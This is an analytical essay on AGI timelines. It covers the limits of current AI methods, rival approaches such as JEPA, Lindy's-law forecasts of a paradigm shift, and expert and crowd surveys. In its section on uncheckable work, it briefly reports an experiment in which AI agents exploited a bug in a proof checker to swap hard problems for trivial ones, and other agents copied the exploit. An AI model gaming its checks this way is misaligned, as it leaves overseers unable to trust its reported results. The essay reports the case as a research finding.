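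In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), writing for Google DeepMind, report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods aren't enough for AGI, even with these additions. They expect researchers to add lasting memory and much more practice at taking actions, which they count as evolutions of the present approach. They use "paradigm shift" to mean something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether developers can add the missing abilities to large pretrained networks or will have to start again with a different approach.

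### Learning on the job

A model's weights stop changing when its training ends. It can still use the text in its context window, which is the amount it can take in at once, but it keeps nothing when that text is gone. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, considers this lack of persistent memory a major reason language models won't reach human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Training a model continuously is difficult because changing its weights to suit a new task can damage older abilities that depend on the same weights, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

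Developers work around this by letting models write notes, search stored documents and use longer context windows. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 40,000 tokens, so a window of a million tokens would hold about 25 days' worth. The standard transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the window quadruples the computation for those comparisons. Newer designs such as Mamba avoid this quadratic growth. However, notes preserve facts much better than they preserve skills such as negotiation.

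Models with frozen weights now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so this limitation hasn't stopped progress so far. But METR designs its tasks for people new to the project, so they hardly test whether a model would become more useful after six months in the same job, as most employees do.

Some of the proposed replacements have this problem too. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a robot that practises for millions of steps and then meets different lighting or an object that weighs less than it expected. LeCun and colleagues at New York University needed to develop a way for the robot's model to adapt while it plans, so switching to another kind of model was not enough to solve the problem.

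### A hundred thousand times the data

Today's AI systems train on far more data than people learn from. Learner drivers in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Even without the simulated miles, that is over 130,000 times as far. The gap is similar for language models. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day reaches about 290 million tokens by the age of 20, while a pretraining run the size of Grok 4's needs about 37 trillion.

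The usual explanation is that training changes the weights only slightly with each example, so a pattern has to recur many times before the network captures it. People also start with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

Both comparisons overstate how much more efficiently people learn. A learner driver has already spent 16 years seeing and moving, much of Waymo's mileage came after its cars were good enough to carry passengers, and a language model learns far more subjects than any person. But even if accounting for these differences shrank the gap a hundredfold, a thousandfold gap would remain.

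A developer pays for this training only once. Each person needs fifty hours of practice to learn to drive, but one trained system can drive every car in a fleet. A trained model can also pick up an invented word from a single example in its context window, so a model that learns slowly in training may still learn quickly in use. Where simulators are accurate enough, developers can use more compute to generate more experience. Slow learning matters most where examples are rare and nobody can simulate them, such as a new disease or a company's decision to enter a new market, because more money may not buy more data in those cases.

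### Watching and doing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that an agent can't learn to act by passively observing text or video. Text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume readers share, and observation alone tends to teach which things occur together rather than what causes what.

Genewein and colleagues list a related fault called self-delusion. Suppose a model learns medicine from records in which doctors prescribed a drug only after a positive test, but the records omit the test results. The model learns that patients who get the drug usually have the disease. If it then prescribes the drug, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is ill. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct this error. To correct it, the model has to act and see what happens, or someone has to supply the missing information.

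This is a strong objection to training only on recorded data, but developers no longer do only that. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining or more. In those tasks the model acts and gets feedback, though mostly inside a computer.

There is much less evidence about the physical world. The best results of 2026 were in mathematics and software, so they are little evidence of whether a large pretrained model could run a kitchen. AAAI considered having a body sufficient for learning about cause and effect but not strictly necessary, and saw no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots. Current systems look weak at physical work, but nobody has shown that this weakness is permanent.

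### Work that no program can mark

The value of reinforcement learning depends on how often the scoring goes wrong. Suppose a model's attempts are correct with probability q, and the checker passes every correct attempt but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that really are correct is

q / (q + (1 − q)f)

If half of a model's attempts are correct and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the rest, 99% of the answers it accepts are right. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, the same checker accepts ten wrong answers for every right one, so training mostly rewards mistakes. In mathematics, a model can learn from extremely rare successes because the proof checker Lean has an error rate close to zero, but there is no comparably reliable checker for business plans.

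Even a formal checker can have a bug that agents exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

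Developers can use AI graders, ask people to judge a sample, or train agents on goals with a measurable result, such as a successful experiment. An AI grader costs little to run but can make the same mistakes as the model it grades, and real experiments can take months. So far these workarounds have produced weaker results than exact checking, as with the AI-designed tests that METR's researchers judged useless. Progress on work that is hard to judge is probably possible but expensive, and it could remain slow even while AI improves quickly at mathematics.

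### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a contributor to the DeepMind report, proposes a deeper limit. Today's models learn mainly from words, equations and pictures that people made, so they start with concepts that people had already extracted from the world. They may become very good at combining those concepts but still be unable to form basic new ones. Lerchner argues that computation can't form such concepts without an "experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality.

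The main argument is a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A language model trained only on what was known in Newton's time seems unable to work out twentieth-century physics, but this is weak evidence of a limit specific to the present approach, because people couldn't do it from that starting point either. They needed more than two centuries, with telescopes, laboratories and many failed theories, so a fair test would give the model instruments and time. A related objection is that a model would have to experience the world to make such discoveries. If that means interacting with the world, a robot could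 qualify. If it means being conscious, it is hard to see what experiment could settle the question.

A milder version of the hypothesis, which is easier to defend, is that the speed of experiments could limit discovery even if a model's ideas were excellent. New concepts about the world need testing against the world, and faster computers don't speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of a crop. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI agents might still greatly outperform people through speed, memory and numbers.

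### What the year's proofs say about new ideas

The hypothesis that the present approach has limits it cannot overcome faced a hard test in mathematics in 2026. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas, according to Understanding AI. Eight months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude had a proof.

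An earlier result looks more like recombination. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said it combined many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The proof of the full hypothesis struck him at first glance as completely different. A first impression of a 17-million-line proof is weak evidence, but Keating knows the subject well and had just said the opposite about the earlier proof.

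Nobody can yet say which new concepts, if any, the Riemann proof contains. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Alpöge also contributed to the proof, choosing the approach and steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he says he doesn't fully understand.

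Mathematicians may soon be able to compare Claude's proof with a human one. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which they are still checking. If it is correct and has the same central idea as Claude's, then a person could find that idea without AI. If the two proofs have little in common, the case that Claude found something new gets stronger.

The results so far bear on several different claims about novelty:

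- AI can only repeat what is in its training data. This is now plainly false, since nobody had proofs of these theorems to train it on.
- AI can only combine known ideas. The quasi-Riemann proof fits this claim, though such combinations can evidently be worth a great deal. The Riemann proof may refute it once people understand the argument.
- AI can't form basic concepts from raw observation. The proofs leave this untouched. People supplied the definitions, the axioms and the question, which Riemann posed in 1859, and the model never had to decide what to measure.

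The year's mathematical results therefore rule out the crude version of the barrier and are evidence against the middle one. People who predicted that language models would never do original mathematics should revise their view of the present approach substantially, but those whose doubts concern physics or biology have less reason to.

### How the alternatives would work

Language models learn to predict the next token. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts something else. An encoder E turns what the system sees into a short list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates what that list will be after an action a. Training reduces

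‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the scene now and y is the scene afterwards. In a video of a tree on a windy day, a system that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf goes. JEPA can discard the leaves and keep the fact that the tree stays where it is. To plan, the system tries out possible actions in this compressed space and picks the ones whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun called language models a dead end again in July, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, and in September he dismissed pixel prediction as a false problem in a talk covered by Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026).

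If a JEPA encoder gives the same numbers for every scene, the prediction error is zero but the system has learned nothing. A version called LeJEPA prevents this by pushing the numbers to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In May 2026 LeCun and two colleagues proved under what conditions this recovers the true state of the world, such as an object's position and speed, apart from a rotation of the axes. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that the true variables have to be Gaussian and the training data has to cover the possibilities roughly evenly.

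The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The model recovered the joint angles accurately, with an R² of about 0.95, when the data covered the arm's positions evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is a difficulty for the approach because a useful robot spends most of its time pursuing goals. A separate benchmark from LeCun's group found that current world models are brittle.

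Other results are promising but small. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen. VL-JEPA, with 1.6 billion weights, matched the best 2-billion-weight vision-language models and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* rightly says the matching scores are no great feat in themselves. No model from this research competes with the leading models on general tasks.

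LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, which also builds world models, raised about $1 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. At $38 billion a gigawatt, AMI's entire round would pay for about 27 megawatts of data centre, roughly the capacity Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has tried JEPA at the scale of a leading language model, so its modest results are only weak evidence against it.

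David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mainly from its own experience. One of the basic methods, which Sutton helped develop in the 1980s, is temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's estimate of how good its situation s is, r is the reward it gets, s′ is the situation it reaches, γ sets how much the future counts, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program rates its position at 0.5, makes a move without winning or losing, and reaches a position it rates at 0.7. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, it raises the earlier rating by a tenth of the difference, to 0.52. The rule uses no human examples, so human knowledge doesn't limit how good the agent can become.

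The best result from learning by trial and error without human examples is still AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Those games have exact rules and clear outcomes. In the open world, an agent that starts from nothing may act at random for a very long time before it receives any reward. Pretraining avoids this by giving the agent sensible first guesses, which is a good argument for keeping it. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, has left DeepMind to pursue learning without human examples at a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion.

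Ilya Sutskever is less specific about what would replace the present approach. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted by the publication Transformer. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 but has published almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders have no results to judge.

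Gary Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. A symbolic program stores a rule with variables, such as "if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C", and applies it exactly to any values, including new ones. A neural network estimates a likely answer from patterns and can fail on unfamiliar cases. The strongest results for hybrids are arguably the year's computer-checked proofs. Marcus can fairly say that the proofs needed symbolic tools, but his opponents can reply that the neural network found the argument and that adding a checker required no new core technology. Leading developers already give their models tools like these, so spending on hybrids is hard to separate from spending on the present approach.

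### Three types of expert view

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three types and split one of them into a nearer and a more sceptical end.

| Type | View of the present approach | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Enough for AGI, with small improvements | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | A sound base that needs specific new designs | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
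| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Runs into fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | May advance quickly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

They place Anthropic's Dario Amodei in the first type. LeCun is a paradigm shift advocate, and Marcus is at the more sceptical end. Sutskever, Silver and Sutton would also fit among the paradigm shift advocates, though probably closer to the present approach, since they all still rely on neural networks and large amounts of compute. Economic sceptics disagree with the others about adoption, so they can hold any view of the technical limits.

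Maximalists have the better recent record. They point out that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that no established principle sets a point at which they must fail. Synthetic data, tools and longer reasoning have so far overcome many of the obstacles critics raised. But this doesn't show that the next one can be overcome. The maximalists' own companies also keep adding new methods, and by 2026 hardly anyone was relying on pretraining alone.

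Each type also combines beliefs that a person could hold separately. Someone could think that AGI needs a new architecture and still expect it soon, because today's AI might help invent it. Sarma and colleagues also describe the opposite view, that current systems can't make the conceptual leap needed to design their own successors. They suggest checking whether the improvements from training runs costing $10 billion or more carry over to genuinely new tasks.

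In the best-known survey on the question, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, which seems to support the critics. AAAI's panel of 24 researchers surveyed the wider field, and 475 people responded, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

That wording leaves out whether current approaches could succeed with improvements, so a researcher who expects large neural networks to reach AGI with better memory and more reinforcement learning could honestly answer "unlikely". The question also gave no date. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. About two thirds of the sample worked in academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers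 are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey is still good evidence that many researchers doubted pure scaling in early 2025. Its most important limit is that it came before the proofs of 2026, which makes it poor evidence of what researchers think now.

### Telling "cannot" from "not yet"

"Cannot" should mean that no amount of money or ordinary engineering would help. "Cannot cheaply" means that a workaround exists but costs too much for most uses, and "does not yet" means that the ability is missing but nothing known stands in its way. A few questions help to sort a proposed limit:

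- Does the argument cover the whole system, with its tools, memory and reinforcement learning, or only a bare next-token predictor?
- Have newer models improved on the same test? Hallucinations and several other faults that critics called fundamental have become less common, according to Genewein and colleagues, which suggests "does not yet".
- How does the cost of the workaround grow? If each small gain needs ten times the data or labour, "cannot cheaply" is the better description.
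- Can people do it under the same conditions? If not, failure says little about a gap between people and AI.
- Does the proposed alternative do any better on the same task?

None of the five limits has been shown to be insurmountable for the present approach as a whole. The last two columns of the table list results that should change people's minds.

| Proposed limit | Best current label | Would count against the critics | Would count against the defenders |
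|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting learning | Does not yet | After six months in one job, a model clearly outperforms a fresh copy with the same notes | Several more generations of models gain almost nothing from time in a job |
| High data needs | Cannot cheaply | A model masters a new field from about as much material as a student gets | Ability stops rising in fields with little data, despite better simulators and synthetic data |
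| Weak physical models | Does not yet | A large pretrained model reliably does unfamiliar chores in an unfamiliar house | A world model does those chores with far less compute, while pretrained models of any size fail |
| Need for checkable answers | Cannot cheaply | Training on proofs and code also improves research judgement in blind comparisons | Judgement stays flat for two generations while scores on checkable work climb |
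| Abstraction barrier | Unknown | A model that has seen only older science, but has instruments, finds a later concept for itself | Experts find only familiar ideas in the 2026 proofs, and models with instruments never get beyond existing concepts |

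## Estimating how soon another approach could take over

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that human-level AI isn't necessarily decades away, even if one of these limits is real and further progress needs a new approach. People who expect such a limit often conclude that the wait will be that long. Alexander tried to estimate its length.

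### Alexander's argument

Alexander first asks how different the new approach would have to be. He lists the main steps that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. LeCun would keep deep learning but drop language models, so his alternative departs from this path around 2017 and needs an advance about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may take an advance as large as deep learning itself.

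For the timing, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

a / (a + t)

This estimate assumes that the longer it has been since the last advance of a given size, the longer the next is likely to take. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median wait for another advance that large is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three years and about a 36% chance that it comes within five. For an advance as large as deep learning, the wait so far is 16 years, and the chance of another within five years is about 24%.

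A one-in-four chance within three to five years puts the new approach in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about when believers in language models expect AGI. Alexander concludes that needing a new approach is no reason to ignore the near future. That conclusion would hold even if the true odds were half as high, but a forecast with dates requires the rule to be accurate.

### Where the rule comes from

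The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment of its life. If T is its total lifetime and X is the fraction that has already passed, its current age is a = XT. It lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means X is at most a/(a + t). If X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the thing lasts at least t more years is a/(a + t).

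The rule gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that of 44 New York plays running on the day his earlier paper came out, 40 had closed, all within their ranges. The ranges were also right for about 95% of 313 world leaders. But the ranges are so wide that this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. For the next transformer-sized advance, the range runs from early 2027 to the 2370s.

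Caves (2008) showed in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's derivation works only while the thing's age is unknown. Once we know the age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last, and Gott's rule is right only if we have no idea of the time scale. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917, so the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Giving each of the 30 teams an equal chance every year makes it 26%. The 26% forecast was better because it took the number of teams into account, though the team's win in 2005 is little evidence of that.

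Gott accepts that data on similar cases can give a better estimate than his rule. He also wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are seeing it at its start rather than at a random moment. People are asking what will replace the transformer at a time of record spending on AI, which doesn't look like a random moment either. It is hard to say which way that biases the answer. Alexander himself, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, presents Lindy's law as a default for someone who knows nothing about the process, but we know quite a lot about AI research.

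### Counting past breakthroughs

A forecaster can instead take a list of past breakthroughs, count how many followed the first one, and assume a constant yearly rate, as in the earlier estimates for slowdowns. That treats the rate as known, which is a stretch with so few events. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, start with no preference for any scale of rate, update on the record, and average over the rates that remain plausible. The chance of no event in the next t years is then

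(1 + t/T)^(−S)

where S is the number of events on the list and T runs from the first of them to now. With one event this is exactly a/(a + t). Alexander's rule is therefore what a forecaster gets from a list with a single item on it.

The table uses Alexander's landmarks and dates the first neural networks to 1958.

| Breakthroughs on the list | Chance of another within five years, constant rate | Chance with an uncertain rate |
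|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | – | 36% |
| Deep learning only | – | 24% |
| Neural networks, deep learning | 7% | 13% |
| Deep learning, transformer | 27% | 42% |
| All six | 31% | 35% |
| The four since 2010 | 61% | 66% |

The figures in the last column are higher because Sevilla and Erdil in effect add one imaginary event to the record. They acknowledge that this makes the rule too aggressive when there is little evidence. The choice of list affects the estimate far more than the choice of formula, and defensible lists can give estimates as different as 10% and 60%.

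The choice of starting date is just as flexible. The attention mechanism dates from 2014, three years before the transformer. Counting from 2014 lowers Alexander's 36% to 29%, and counting from ChatGPT in 2022 raises it to 56%. The gaps between landmarks are also very uneven. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and the transformer came seven years after that. One commenter in *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI*, a 2022 discussion, called the transformer's arrival unusually quick and warned that it was only one data point.

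Listing only steps that researchers have measured as large would help. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute training then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute: the switch from LSTMs (an older network that reads text one word at a time) to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. In an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer contributed only about 20% of the gains, or nearly two years' worth of progress. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from models with at most 29 million weights, so their 88% is uncertain. If it is roughly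 right, there have been very few big steps, and two events are too few to give a reliable rate.

Forecasts from counts like these have failed before. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) found that a different technique had dominated AI research in nearly every decade since the 1950s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, so deep learning might soon lose its dominance. Deep learning still dominates. At one change per decade, there was a bit more than an even chance of a change by now, so the miss alone doesn't discredit the method. The article's more interesting mistake was omitting the transformer, which had been introduced a year and a half earlier.

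### More researchers and harder ideas

Calendar years may be the wrong unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 2017. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a method that counts each researcher-year or unit of compute as an attempt. If research effort has grown 20% a year and continues to, the next five years will contain nearly twice as much work as the past nine, which raises the chance of a transformer-sized advance within five years from 36% to 65%.

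Ideas also get harder to find. If a big advance takes 10% more work each year, the 65% falls to 50%. At 20% more work each year, it returns to 36%, and at 30% it drops to 24%. Alexander expects the two effects to roughly cancel, as he thinks they usually have in other fields. He also expects AI's help with research to shorten the wait, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound.

That seems too confident. Most of the extra researchers are improving large transformers, so the effort going into rivals has grown much less than the field. AI also helps most with well-specified work and least with choosing a research direction, which is most of what finding a new approach involves. On the other hand, AI makes it much easier to try out an odd idea, and if language models did stall, a lot of talent and money would become available for alternatives. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI, quoted in *The Last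 Architecture Designed by Hand*, bets that a new architecture could improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, though he gave no date for it.

### From discovery to takeover

All of these odds are for discovery. The transformer shows how long the rest can take.

- June 2017: Google researchers publish the design and show that it translates better than earlier systems.
- 2018: OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT beat older designs on many language tests.
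- 2019: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, writes passable paragraphs.
- 2020: GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, does many tasks from a few examples.
- November 2022: ChatGPT brings the technology to the public.

The transformer led its own field within about a year and a half, but it took five years to reach a mass product. Alexander says that most of those years were spent scaling up, and that a successor found in 2030 could have enormous compute almost at once because developers have already built the data centres. He is about half right, since GPT-3 came three years after the original paper, but OpenAI then spent much of the next two and a half years learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant. A successor might need a similar period of learning, even with ample compute.

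How much carries over also depends on what the successor is. The transformer spread quickly partly because it let developers' existing chips process a whole passage in parallel during training, as Wikipedia's *Transformer (deep learning)* explains. Another neural network would probably run on today's chips too. But Genewein and colleagues mention spiking neurons and analogue computing among the possible shifts, and those might need new hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture. Cleaned data, test suites and engineers would mostly carry over, but trained weights might not.

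The table applies Alexander's rule again with a fixed delay between discovery and takeover.

| Delay | Transformer-sized, within 5 years | Within 10 years | Deep-learning-sized, within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 53% | 24% | 38% |
| 1 year | 31% | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 years | 18% | 44% | 11% | 30% |
| 5 years | 0% | 36% | 0% | 24% |

The zeros depend on the assumption that nobody has found the successor yet. But it may already exist in a little-noticed paper, in which case part of the delay has already passed.

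A new approach also has further to catch up if the present one is still improving. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage over LSTMs at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. Today's algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so a one-time gain of that size would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress. A rival with that advantage that took three years to mature would be slightly behind, unless it could adopt the improvements made in the meantime. Catching up would be much easier if the present approach had stalled.

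The rival approaches known today are far behind. In August 2026 the company Pathway described BDH-CQ, which it calls a post-transformer model. It has 150 million weights and solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test from 2019. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, a small OpenAI model did slightly better at about 11 times the cost, and many other models score far higher. The result is promising on cost, but it covers only one kind of puzzle, with a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

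Forecasters who know how far behind the rivals are can beat Lindy's law over short periods. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, will_aldred and elifland asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether transformers would still lead on January 1, 2027. In October 2024 the forecasters said 72%, close to the 77% that Lindy's law gives for a seven-year-old design. By November 2025 Lindy's law gave 88%, while the forecasters said 98%. The higher figure was clearly more sensible, because little more than a year was left and no rival was near the frontier.

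### Absorption instead of replacement

New ideas often become part of the existing approach. Around 2016, reinforcement learning looked like a separate approach to AI, with DeepMind's Go programs as its great success. Developers now use it to improve pretrained language models, and the results are still considered language models. Both landmarks that Alexander lists after the transformer were also absorbed into the existing approach.

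The same thing is happening again with attention. Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens, keeping only those that seem to matter. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek put a version into its models and roughly halved its prices. Subquadratic, a Miami company, announced a new class of model based on the same idea, then conceded that it hadn't trained the model from scratch. A former OpenAI researcher thought it was almost certainly an existing open model with sparse attention added.

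Absorption is attractive to a company that has spent billions on its current models, because it can adopt the new idea without giving up the old ones. It also affects which of the odds above are relevant. A transformer-sized advance would most likely be just a new architecture, which hardly counts as replacement. The deep-learning columns, which show odds of 11 to 20% within five years for a delay of one to three years, are a better guide to replacement in the fuller sense. Those odds are probably still too high, because some advances as large as deep learning would also be absorbed.

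### Forecasting past the change

Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects. Researchers can study the next improvements to the present approach because large teams are already working on them, but a real shift would probably come only in response to that approach reaching its limits. A scaling law for transformers also provides no information about other kinds of systems.

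Alexander thinks the trend can be extended anyway. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the big developers tried the alternatives they already had, after which progress would resume where it left off and at the same rate. But the last big change of method did alter the rate. After reasoning models arrived in 2024, METR's time horizon grew two to three times as fast. A slowdown is just as conceivable. In Alexander's own example of one technology succeeding another, the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

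The estimate of "a few months" also looks optimistic. LeCun's group has worked on its alternative for years without producing a model that competes at general tasks. A developer in trouble would also have to choose among several such alternatives, with little evidence about how any of them performs at full scale.

Some forecasts would hold even if another approach took over. Existing models would still work, so the best available AI wouldn't get worse. The chips and power stations would still be there, and estimates of the world's compute in 2031 hardly depend on what runs on it. Tests such as the time horizon measure what a system can do, however it works, so a forecaster could compare the new system with the old trend as soon as it was released. Genewein and colleagues also recommend studying the theoretical limits of intelligence, which would apply to any approach.

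Forecasters should also get some warning before another approach takes over. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. A rival whose advantage grows like this as its developers train larger versions, even if it is still far behind the best models, deserves much more attention than one with a single striking score. If a leading company then moved its main training run to the new approach, the forecaster should stop using Lindy's law and start estimating the remaining delay.

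## Weighing surveys, markets and individual forecasters

By this point a forecaster has an independent estimate built from trends, inputs and possible limits. Other people's forecasts can correct it, but they are hard to compare. Forecasts available in 2026 gave dates of 2028, 2033, 2050 and 2098 for something like human-level AI. Much of that spread comes from who answered, when they answered and how the question was worded.

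### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey in October 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. It had 2,778 participants from six top AI conferences and journals, according to AI Impacts, the organisation that runs it. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

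The median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. This is odd because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the question as one about when occupations could be automated, and the survey's researchers don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations are so far apart. Perhaps respondents thought of work like translating a document when asked about tasks, and of a surgeon when asked about occupations.

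The wording of a question can change people's forecasts even when the definition stays the same. A survey can give people a probability and ask for the year, or give them a year and ask for the probability. Someone who answers 2045 when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50% may say 30% when asked for the chance by 2045. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects move the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

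The published median also depends on the analysis. Each respondent gives only three pairs of year and probability. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that the analyst must then fit a curve through each set of three and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

In a newer round, from December 2024, the two medians moved to 2042 and 2098. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, Portfolio.hu reports. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from. The results came out only in September 2026, so the newest large survey of AI researchers reflects their views from almost two years ago.

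### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is based on a much more recent survey, run between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute questioned its panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

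The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote these dates without that assumption. Experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% only by about 2057. These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of separate answers may not give the median of the combined forecasts.

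Strictly, the panel forecast whether more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. This settles who decides the outcome, but it can also cause confusion. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had to correct its account of an earlier result for a related reason. If everyone expects 30% of the panel to describe progress as rapid, the chance that a majority will do so is close to zero, not 30%.

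### Markets and crowds

Metaculus pools its users' forecasts without having them bet money. In February 2026, the combined forecast of about 2,000 users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to the two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted rapid progress. The scorecard gives the median of the 2,778-person survey as 2040, but the correct figure is 2047, so forecasts quoted second-hand need checking against the originals.

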